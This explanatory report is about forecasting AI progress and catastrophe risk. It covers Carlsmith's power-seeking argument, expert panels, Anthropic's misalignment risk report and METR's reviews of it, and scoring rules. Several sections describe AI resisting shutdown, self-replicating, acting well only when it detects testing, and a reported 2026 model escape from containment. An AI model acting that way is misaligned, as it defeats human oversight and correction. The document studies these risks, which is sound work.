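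Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is even larger at higher reliability. He estimates that the 80% horizon implied by a model's benchmark scores is 33 times as long as the horizon for real work in OpenAI's data, and 41 times as long as in Google's. He also finds that the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark extrapolations predicted. If this slower growth continues, the projected dates for a one-month horizon will be far too early for most offices.

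His ratios are rough because he inferred the benchmark horizons from an index of capabilities instead of using METR's direct measurements. They also exclude Anthropic, which has not published comparable data and may be ahead. Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured. Work that takes an hour for an OpenAI researcher, who already knows the company's code, may take METR's contractors much longer, which would make a one-hour task at OpenAI harder than a one-hour task at METR.

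Slower growth on messy work would also weaken the feedback loop, since choosing which research to pursue is one of the hardest tasks to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company now has an AI "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also warns that overall progress will probably lag behind its figures for coding and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

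AI's effects do not always lag, judging by revenue. Customers spent almost twice as much on AI as the AI Digest's forecasters expected, even though those forecasters were more optimistic about AI than most people. Businesses can pay for AI that does part of a job long before it can do the whole job reliably. A finance ministry that wants to forecast tax receipts from AI companies should therefore extrapolate their revenue. A labour ministry worried about office jobs would learn more from repeated tests on real office work than from revenue or METR's time horizon.

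## Forecasting an AI catastrophe

To estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, a government needs to estimate when very capable AI will arrive, how likely it is to do enormous harm or help somebody do it, and how likely people are to fail to prevent that harm. Forecasters who agree about the date can disagree a hundredfold about the danger, and a single overall figure doesn't show why. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 38 to 51% of AI researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. An official can't tell from these answers whether the researchers expected AI to be uncontrollable or governments to be careless.

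### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits one scenario, in which AI seeks power nobody meant it to have, into six premises and gives each a probability. Money, computers and influence are useful for most goals, so a system that plans ahead has a reason to acquire them and to resist people who try to stop it. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so their product is the chance that all six hold by 2070.

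| Premise | Chance, if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford AI that plans, understands what power would do for it, and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or hacking | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
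| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Several of these estimates take into account people's efforts to prevent the disaster. Carlsmith gave only 40% to the premise about the difficulty of building safe systems because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems, and companies to have legal and commercial reasons not to release a system they distrusted. But a system might behave well until it was in use, and a company might release one it distrusted for fear of losing to a competitor. He also expected smaller incidents to give warning before the damage reached $1 trillion, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Even after that much damage, governments could ban or restrict the technology,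 as some countries cut back nuclear power after accidents.

A forecast of AI progress directly affects only the first number. Someone who is certain that such systems will be possible by 2070 can replace 65% with 100%, which raises the total to 7.9%. Faster progress might also raise the later numbers, since people would have less time to learn from each failure, but forecasters would have to judge that separately because a graph of time horizons doesn't measure it.

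Modest changes to every premise matter more. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises raises the overall probability from 5.1% to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

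People who substitute their own numbers can easily overlook the conditions attached to each one. The 65% for $1 trillion of damage assumes that people have built power-seeking systems that look attractive to use. Without that assumption, Carlsmith's figures imply a 14% chance. Replacing 65% with 14% in the calculation would count the earlier doubts twice and give an overall probability of 1.1%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he left the six original probabilities in the report, so readers can't tell which ones had changed. Superforecasters who reviewed the argument for Good Judgment estimated a lower risk than his original 5%. Forecasters can differ widely on the total without differing widely on each step. Halving Carlsmith's probabilities for unsafe systems being easier to build, for $1 trillion of damage and for a permanent loss of power reduces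 the total to 0.64%. That is close to the 0.38% that the median superforecaster in the XPT gave for extinction from AI by 2100, though extinction is a narrower outcome.

### Whether multiplying understates the risk

One criticism of this method is that adding steps tends to lower the final estimate. People are reluctant to call anything 95% likely. If ten steps each have a true chance of 95%, the chance of all ten is 60%, but a cautious forecaster who says 85% each time will get 20%. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Forecasters may also fail to properly imagine that the earlier steps have happened. If AI that escaped control had just caused $1 trillion of damage, that would show that safeguards were poor, which should make the next failure look more likely.

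Carlsmith tested for this by compressing the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. He considered this a weak test because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. Compression can also make the estimate too high by hiding how many things have to go wrong.

A stronger objection is that a catastrophe doesn't need all six premises. A laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one by accident. A less sophisticated system than the first premise describes might also seek power. Carlsmith therefore called the product of his six probabilities a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe and suggested adding a percentage point or two. Neither the 5% nor this addition covers people who use AI to seize power or to kill on a large scale, so a minister who quotes 5% as "the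 risk from AI" would be understating it. If those routes carried an independent 3% risk, the total would be about 8%.

Carlsmith also had doubts that pointed the other way, toward the possibility that he might be overestimating the risk. Detailed stories about the future usually turn out to be wrong, often in ways nobody discussed, and most of the people he talked to about the risk were already worried.

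Carlsmith's decomposition is more useful for finding where forecasters disagree than for estimating the overall probability of catastrophe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches his premises to narrower claims that researchers can check against evidence. One claim is that some AI systems will be able to detect whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could behave well only while people are testing it.

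### An attempt to find the source of the disagreement

In an adversarial collaboration published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with extreme views on opposing sides to find out why they disagreed. At the start, the median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25% in the concerned group and 0.1% in the sceptical group. Participants each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours reading, discussing and forecasting. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, which still differed by a factor of more than 150.

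The Institute's research director discusses four possible explanations for the groups' disagreement in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different things in the next few years, expected different things in the long run, or held different views of the world in general. Karger rejects the first explanation because each side could follow the other's arguments by the end. This result weakens critics' claim that the XPT failed to change minds because the discussion was poor.

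To test the second explanation, the Institute asked participants to forecast events before 2030 and say how each outcome would change their estimate of the risk. An event that would change someone's mind is called a crux. The best crux would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap, so governments probably can't settle the argument by waiting a few years.

The most interesting crux was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but if it happened they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't, their estimate would only have to fall to 0.091% for the average to remain 0.1% (0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.091% ≈ 0.1%). So the two groups partly agreed about what would be frightening but disagreed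 about whether it would happen.

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The incident doesn't resolve the crux, which requires an independent finding about all three abilities. Still, someone who gave that finding a 1% chance in 2023 now has good reason to revisit that estimate.

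The groups agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant fields. But they may have pictured different systems, and one that narrowly passes this test would be less dangerous than one that passes it easily.

The concerned group and the sceptics were also surprisingly close about the distant future. The Institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including extinction caused by AI and the loss of at least half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing. The concerned group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. A 30% chance spread evenly over 1,000 years is about 3.5% a century, far more than the sceptics' 0.1% by 2100. The wider definition accounts for some of the difference, but Karger concludes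 that much of the dispute is about when AI becomes dangerous.

People who expect the danger in 2040 and people who expect it in 2300 could support the same research on controlling AI but disagree about whether to restrict companies now. Karger also found significant evidence that general views of the world matter, such as views on how well regulators and institutions respond to a threat. More information about AI is unlikely to change these views.

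### What LEAP's panel expected in 2026

The adversarial collaboration chose people because they disagreed. In LEAP's ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to a larger panel. It asked how likely AI would be to cause a global catastrophe (more than 10% of people dead within five years) if AI progress until 2030 were slow, and if it were rapid. The table shows the experts' median answers.

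| AI-caused catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In both scenarios, about half of the century's risk falls before 2050. Rapid progress raises the risk more than twelvefold in the next few years, compared with fivefold for the later dates.

Panellists on both sides agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the 10% threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first, as Carlsmith hoped warning incidents would.

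The median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid. The Institute also divided each person's figure for AI by their figure for all causes. The median share was 67% if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. These shares depend heavily on what people count as an AI catastrophe. If a faulty AI warning system led to a nuclear war, one panellist might attribute the deaths to AI and another to nuclear weapons. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming part of nearly every possible cause of catastrophe, while those who gave it a low share thought the other causes were dangerous enough without it.

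The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. Superforecasters are therefore not less worried than experts about every AI risk. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Fewer mentioned transport accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

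Experts also forecast harms that a death toll would not measure. China and Russia are the only two of the ten largest economies that the Economist Intelligence Unit classes as authoritarian. When given no scenario, the median expert expected that number to stay about the same until 2040. In a scenario of rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance at roughly 25% that at least two of the other eight would join them by then, and 5% that at least three would. In the same scenario, experts' median forecast was that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would reach $70 billion by 2031, and they gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more.

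Another large survey appears far more alarming. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in late 2025. According to Axios, they saw a one-in-five chance that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. LEAP's median expert gave only a 1% chance by 2030, even with rapid progress.

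Most of this gap could come from the definitions. LEAP defines a catastrophe as more than 800 million deaths. The Delphi study defined it as more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. LEAP's question about smaller harms also counts losses of $100 billion, and the panel's answers imply about a 16% chance by 2031. The two groups of experts therefore give fairly close estimates for events of roughly similar size. A minister who reads that experts expect an "AI catastrophe" should find out how many deaths the term refers to before comparing the forecast with any other.

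### Why the scenario gap doesn't measure the effect of faster AI

The scenarios behind LEAP's 2% and 10% forecasts probably differ in more than the speed of AI progress, as with the panel's cybercrime forecasts. A government that slowed AI down would therefore not necessarily remove eight percentage points of risk.

The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration said that a long war between major powers would dramatically change its estimate of AI risk, possibly because governments would invest heavily in AI. A war would also be dangerous for reasons largely unrelated to the pace of research.

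As an extreme case, suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 11% in a world with intense rivalry and 1% in a calm one, however fast AI improves. Suppose also that rivalry speeds up research, so that 90% of worlds with rapid progress have intense rivalry, compared with 10% of worlds with slow progress. The risk is then 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10% given rapid progress and 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2% given slow progress. These match the panel's figures, but in this example a government that slowed AI without reducing the rivalry would not lower the risk.

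Slowing AI down would probably reduce the risk by between zero and eight percentage points. The panellists gave a believable reason why speed itself is dangerous, but the Institute says only that the scenarios "partially identify" the additional risk. To learn more, a government would have to ask forecasters about a specific policy. It could ask for the chance of catastrophe if the United States and China agree next year to limit the largest training runs, and the chance if they negotiate but fail to agree. Relations between the countries would also differ between these two cases, so forecasters should say how much of the difference in risk they attribute to the limit.

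The scenario figures work well for prediction, as opposed to policy, even if an official does not know whether the speed of progress causes the risk. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, an official who gave rapid progress a 25% chance would put the risk by 2100 at 4%. Raising that chance to 50%, perhaps because of the evidence of acceleration at Anthropic, would raise the risk to 6%.

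### Assessing the models that exist now

AI companies and outside evaluators write risk reports on particular models, which can help a regulator decide whether a company's current models are safe enough to use. A probability for 2100 is little help with that decision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses misalignment, which means AI pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog analysis, points out that the previous rating was "very low".

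Anthropic's case consists of eight claims. Three of them are that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can conceal, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if such misalignment had gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour.

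Four kinds of evidence are better than one, but they could fail for the same reason. Anthropic lists the possibility that models recognise when they are being tested more often than it believes. If they do, the tests of current models are less reassuring, and so is the good record of earlier models, which rests partly on similar tests.

METR staff assessed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic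 withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A low risk rating that relies on a model's limited capabilities can go out of date within one or two releases. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model has a 2% chance of severe hidden misalignment, safeguards have a 40% chance of failing to contain it, and a model that got past them would have a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.008%. If that last probability is 20% for the next model, the risk rises twentyfold to 0.16%, even though alignment and safeguards are no worse.

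The reviewers' doubt about the methods also limits how much the report should reassure anyone. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If such a report would find the risk "low" 95% of the time when it is low and 70% of the time when it is high, a "low" finding should reduce the official's estimate only to 16%. If the 70% were instead 10%, the estimate should fall below 3%.

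Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their review, which they described as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but a regulator would want an evaluator whose criticism the company could not block.

METR had much greater access for its assessment of automated AI research, published in November as *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A regulator can act on such a finding without knowing the probability of a catastrophe, for example by requiring stronger safeguards once a model crosses the threshold.

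Earlier reviews reached similar conclusions about weaker models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because of their limited capabilities. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, described the risk as "very low but not negligible" and counted several weeks of use without a serious incident as evidence. Such a record can rule out frequent incidents but is weak evidence about rare catastrophes. If a model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each week, there would still be a 92% chance of eight weeks passing without one.

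A "low" rating for today's models doesn't contradict LEAP's long-run figures. The median expert's 1% by 2030, assuming rapid progress, comes to about 0.1% every six months if the risk is spread evenly, which most people would call low. The risk may instead be concentrated in the most capable models of 2029 and 2030, in which case a careful assessment in 2026 should find very little, even if the panel is right. An official who receives a "low" rating should therefore ask what new ability would make the evaluator withdraw it, and how soon forecasters expect a model to have that ability.

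## Judging whether a forecast can be trusted

An official who receives a figure such as the LEAP panel's 1% by 2030 can rarely repeat the work behind it. But in an afternoon, the official can look up how the forecasters did on similar questions, compare their answer with the one a simple rule gives, read their reasons, and find out how much they disagreed.

### Checks a reader can make

A track record is useful only if the forecasters made their predictions before anyone knew the outcomes and the record covers enough questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI systems match superforecasters, gives an example that falls short on both counts. One system's Brier score of 0.108 was slightly better than the 0.111 of the superforecasters' median forecast, but the questions had already resolved. A second test, on live questions, covered only 64 markets, which the developers admitted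 was too few to distinguish the system from the market consensus. If the gap between two forecasters' Brier scores typically varies by 0.1 from one question to the next, it takes about 4,300 questions to tell 0.108 from 0.111.

The simplest rules to compare a forecast with are "nothing will change" and "the trend will continue". Forecasters who depart from both should be able to say why. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports that superforecasters in the XPT expected spending on AI training runs to grow by 6 to 11% a year and experts by 6 to 20%, while Epoch AI's estimate was 34 to 91%. Over eight years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by 2.3, and growth of 34% multiplies it by 10. Trends do end, so this gap alone didn't prove the XPT's forecasters wrong, but it gave readers a reason to look for their argument for slower growth.

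The written reasons for a forecast should explain its number. A reader can test this by asking whether the same text would fit a forecast ten times higher. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) examined the reasons XPT participants gave for their forecasts of extinction from AI and found speculation instead of quantitative models. Some participants imagined an AI that persuades the people who run critical systems to hand over control, or one that cools the planet because computers run better in the cold. Narayanan and Kapoor still praise the XPT for publishing these reasons. When a survey reports only averages, readers can't tell how weak the reasoning is.

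The quickest way to check a forecast is to look at how much forecasters disagree. The median AI expert in the XPT gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, but a quarter of the experts said 12% or more and another quarter said 0.25% or less. Someone who sees only the median would miss this difference, a factor of almost 50. Superforecasters gave a median of 0.38%, and three quarters of them said 1% or less.

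### How the XPT's forecasters have done so far

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results for the first 38 XPT questions to resolve, out of 172. These questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly equivalent to being in the bottom 3% of the field.

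The groups tied overall, but their forecasts on particular subjects contained large errors. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Their score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Their score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
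| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, where the experts made the larger errors. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was too high by a factor of 32, and the experts' by a factor of 60.

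In each case the experts expected their own field to move faster than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. An official with a question about AI capabilities therefore has some reason to prefer the AI experts, regardless of the overall scores. The reason is weak, because most of the results in the table reflect a single burst of progress in language models.

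Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. A no-change rule will always look accurate in years when little changes, but it can never predict a sudden change.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly enough to move a forecaster from the middle of the field to the top sixth. The medians may have been more accurate than the no-change rule, but the evidence is weak. They were not more accurate than trend extrapolation. Someone who commissions a forecast should therefore work out the trend before paying for a panel, and then use the panel's median forecast rather than the forecast of its most impressive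 member.

The Institute had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose views on extinction deserved more weight. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero. A score based on 38 questions depends a good deal on luck, which pulls any measured correlation towards zero, so a weak link could still exist. But the AI Digest survey similarly found that people who expected human-level machines soon were no better than others at forecasting benchmarks.

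The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that general AI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does, the superforecasters' logarithmic score will be 4.6 and the experts' 2.4, a clear win for the experts, since lower scores are better. If he doesn't, the scores will be 0.01 and 0.09, a very small win for the superforecasters. The same asymmetry makes it hard to test any forecast of an unlikely event.

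### Why track records rarely test small probabilities

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it one in a million, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores on that question differ by only 0.0001. A single everyday question is enough to outweigh that difference, because a 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

The Brier score can favour a forecaster who calls a real danger impossible over one who overestimates it. Jewson, in *The problem with the Brier score*, gives the example of an event that happens one time in ten. A forecaster who always says zero can expect a score of 0.1, while one who always says 25% can expect 0.1125, which is worse. Jewson thinks the second forecast is plainly better and wants meteorologists to abandon the Brier score. That goes too far, since a forecaster who says 10% can expect 0.09 and beats both. But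 in practice nobody knows the true probability, and people who use the Brier score to compare two imperfect forecasts of a rare disaster may pick the one that understates the danger.

*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule that, when an event's probability is below 50%, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. The paper suggests choosing a score to suit its use. If officials will sound an alarm when a probability passes some threshold, overconfidence can lead to deaths, and the logarithmic score may be the better choice because its penalty for a forecast of zero is infinite if the event happens.

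Organisers often cap that penalty, which removes the incentive to report small probabilities honestly. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training AI systems to forecast, shows the effect with an optional version of the logarithmic score that treats any probability below 1 in 1,000 as 1 in 1,000. Suppose the true chance of an event is 1 in 10,000. A forecaster who says so receives a tiny penalty each time the event doesn't happen, and the same capped penalty as someone who said zero if it does. Saying zero is therefore the best strategy. The median superforecaster's estimate of the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons, 0.074%, is below that 1 in 1,000 threshold.

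Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a habit of exaggerating small risks is undetectable. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor say that for the truthful forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score, it would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

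The cautious forecaster never gives a probability below the floor, ε = 0.01. The two forecasters therefore differ only on the fraction ε of events whose true probability is below the floor. On those events the cautious forecaster scores worse, on average, by an amount proportional to ε with the logarithmic score and to ε² with the Brier score. Over all questions, the average gaps are therefore proportional to ε² and ε³. With the constants included, the gap is ε²/4 = 0.000025 for the logarithmic score and ε³/3 = 0.00000033 for the Brier score.

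These gaps have to be detected despite the luck in each forecaster's score, whose variance Narayanan and Kapoor put at about 0.1. The number of questions needed is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the gap, so it scales as 1/ε⁴ = 10⁸ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ = 10¹² for the Brier score. These figures leave out the constants. With those included, and with exact variances of 0.25 for the logarithmic score and 0.039 for the Brier score, the numbers are about two billion and two trillion questions, so Narayanan and Kapoor understated the problem on their own assumptions.

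However, they assume that the forecasters answer different questions, so one may get an easier set. In a tournament, both answer the same questions. These two give identical forecasts on 99% of them, and so get the same scores on those questions whatever happens. The relevant variance is therefore that of the difference between their scores, which Serafini and colleagues also use to compare earthquake forecasts. This variance is about ε²/4 for the logarithmic score and ε⁴/3 for the Brier score. The number of questions needed for a 95% chance of ranking the two correctly is 1.645² × variance ÷ gap².

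| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap per question | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Variance of one forecaster's score | 0.25 | 0.039 |
| Questions needed, different sets | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Variance of the difference, same questions | 0.000025 | 0.0000000033 |
| Questions needed, same set | 110,000 | 80,000 |

Only about 1% of the questions in the last row have a true probability below 1%, and the rest don't help tell the forecasters apart. An organiser who asked only about such rare events could identify the cautious forecaster with roughly 1,000 questions. The number is approximate because only about five of the events would happen, and one more or fewer could reverse the ranking. Seismologists can collect this much data because they divide a region into cells a tenth of a degree across and forecast each one. The XPT had only 172 questions across all subjects,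 which is too few.

Counting how many of the forecast events happen is easier than comparing total scores. If a forecaster gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each and none happens, the forecaster is probably overestimating the chances, because if the forecasts were accurate, the chance of that result would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). The same check on one-in-a-million forecasts takes about three million events. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that statistical models with almost equal average scores can treat extremes differently, and that testing forecasts of rare events can take very large samples.

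Narayanan and Kapoor are right that existing track records can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates the chance of rare events, but wrong that no track record ever could. A test with enough coups and bank failures could detect the habit for events of that kind, but it still wouldn't show whether the same forecaster exaggerates the chance of extinction.

### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

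*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method that the XPT later used to reward forecasts for dates after 2030. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into two groups, and pays each person for forecasts close to the other group's median.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may all settle on a lazy answer. Suppose three people forecast how many will die in pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if they agree. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful work. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. Karger and colleagues argue that forecasters can no longer rely on the lazy answers if everyone knows that at least one participant will do the careful work regardless, and if everyone who does that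 work expects the others to reach the same answer.

They also model a forecaster who cares about the truth with weight α and about matching the others with weight π, which grows with the prize. The best answer is a weighted average:

(α × own estimate of the truth + π × expected answer of the others) ÷ (α + π)

The model assumes that everyone receives separate, unbiased information, so a person's best guess about the others' answers is the same as her best guess about the truth, and she does best by answering honestly. If the others share a known bias, honesty is no longer her best strategy. A forecaster who believes the risk is 0.5%, expects the others to say 3%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth should answer (0.5 + 3 × 3) ÷ 4 = 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that forecasters will now treat the XPT's published medians as the expected answer. Forecasts in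 later tournaments could then converge without anybody having learned anything.

Private knowledge creates a similar problem, because a forecaster gains nothing from using a fact that the other group doesn't have. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams miss little. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But if the fact is so obscure that each person has a 1% chance of finding it, the whole team will miss it 61% of the time. A lone expert's warning about a new weapon could easily rest on a fact that obscure.

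The best evidence for the method comes from an experiment in June 2021, in which 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as oil prices, temperatures and Covid cases. One group could win a prize for accuracy, another (the reciprocal group) for coming close to a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by lottery. On a scale where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group. When the organisers scored whole ranges instead of central estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61). The result is encouraging, but on these questions anyone could look up last week's oil price and expect the panel to have done the same, whereas forecasts of extinction have no such common starting point.

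In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues also used the method to forecast American Covid deaths under 13 policies or combinations of policies, with two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters each. The forecasters had to assume that the government adopted each policy immediately and that nothing else changed. Without these assumptions, the forecasts would have had the same flaw as LEAP's scenario figures. Someone could expect more deaths with a mask order because governments order masks when deaths are high. Nobody can observe the same country both with and without a policy, so the researchers could not have rewarded these answers using an ordinary score.

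The two teams, who had no contact, ranked the policies in much the same order (a correlation of 0.83). They thought a combination of a mask order, free masks and three weeks at home would be the most effective, saving over 40,000 lives in 2020. Later research found that contact tracing and bans on large gatherings did relatively little, as the teams had predicted, but several studies found that stay-at-home orders had weaker effects than the forecasters expected.

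The teams' forecasts of total deaths were much too low. Their median for 2020 was 280,000, but the actual figure was just under 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by late September. The teams' agreement was therefore poor evidence that their numbers were right, though their ranking of policies may still have been useful. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, by about 15% on average. An error of that size matters little for a ranking of policies, and it would be small compared with the eightfold gap between the XPT's two medians for extinction from AI.

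Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, make modest claims for such methods. They describe existential risk as a poor fit for ordinary tournaments because feedback is slow and good short-run substitutes are hard to find. They acknowledge that the gains may be small and limited to planning one to five years ahead, but argue that even these would be very valuable.

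### The case against using AI extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor accept AI extinction forecasts as research and think companies may find them helpful, but they object to governments using them. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, reasoning from a tested theory, or showing a good track record, and that none of these is available for AI extinction.

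Narayanan and Kapoor place events on a scale according to how well past cases match them. A coin toss has a perfect reference class, or set of comparable past cases. An insurer's estimate of accident risk might change by 20% depending on which drivers it counts, which is tolerable. A country leaving the eurozone has no exact precedent, but it resembles other failed negotiations and broken treaties. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

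*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Alexander 2024) replies to the general form of this objection. Even without a close precedent, people know that new technologies very rarely destroy the world, which supports a low starting estimate, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts, which supports raising it. The probability someone gives is the result of weighing these considerations. Alexander also says that a person who knew nothing at all should answer 50%. This is less convincing, because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If they are extinction, lesser disaster and no disaster, the same ignorance gives 33%.

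Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities. They say their objection is the empirical one that these particular forecasts are unreliable, so his reply leaves most of their case unanswered. Rough reference classes can show that a forecast of 90% or one in a billion needs a special argument, but they can't help anyone choose between 0.4% and 3%.

Physicists can use theory to estimate how often asteroids of a given size hit Earth and what the effects would be. Forecasts of AI based on the brain's computation rest on far shakier assumptions, and they don't address whether people would keep control of AI.

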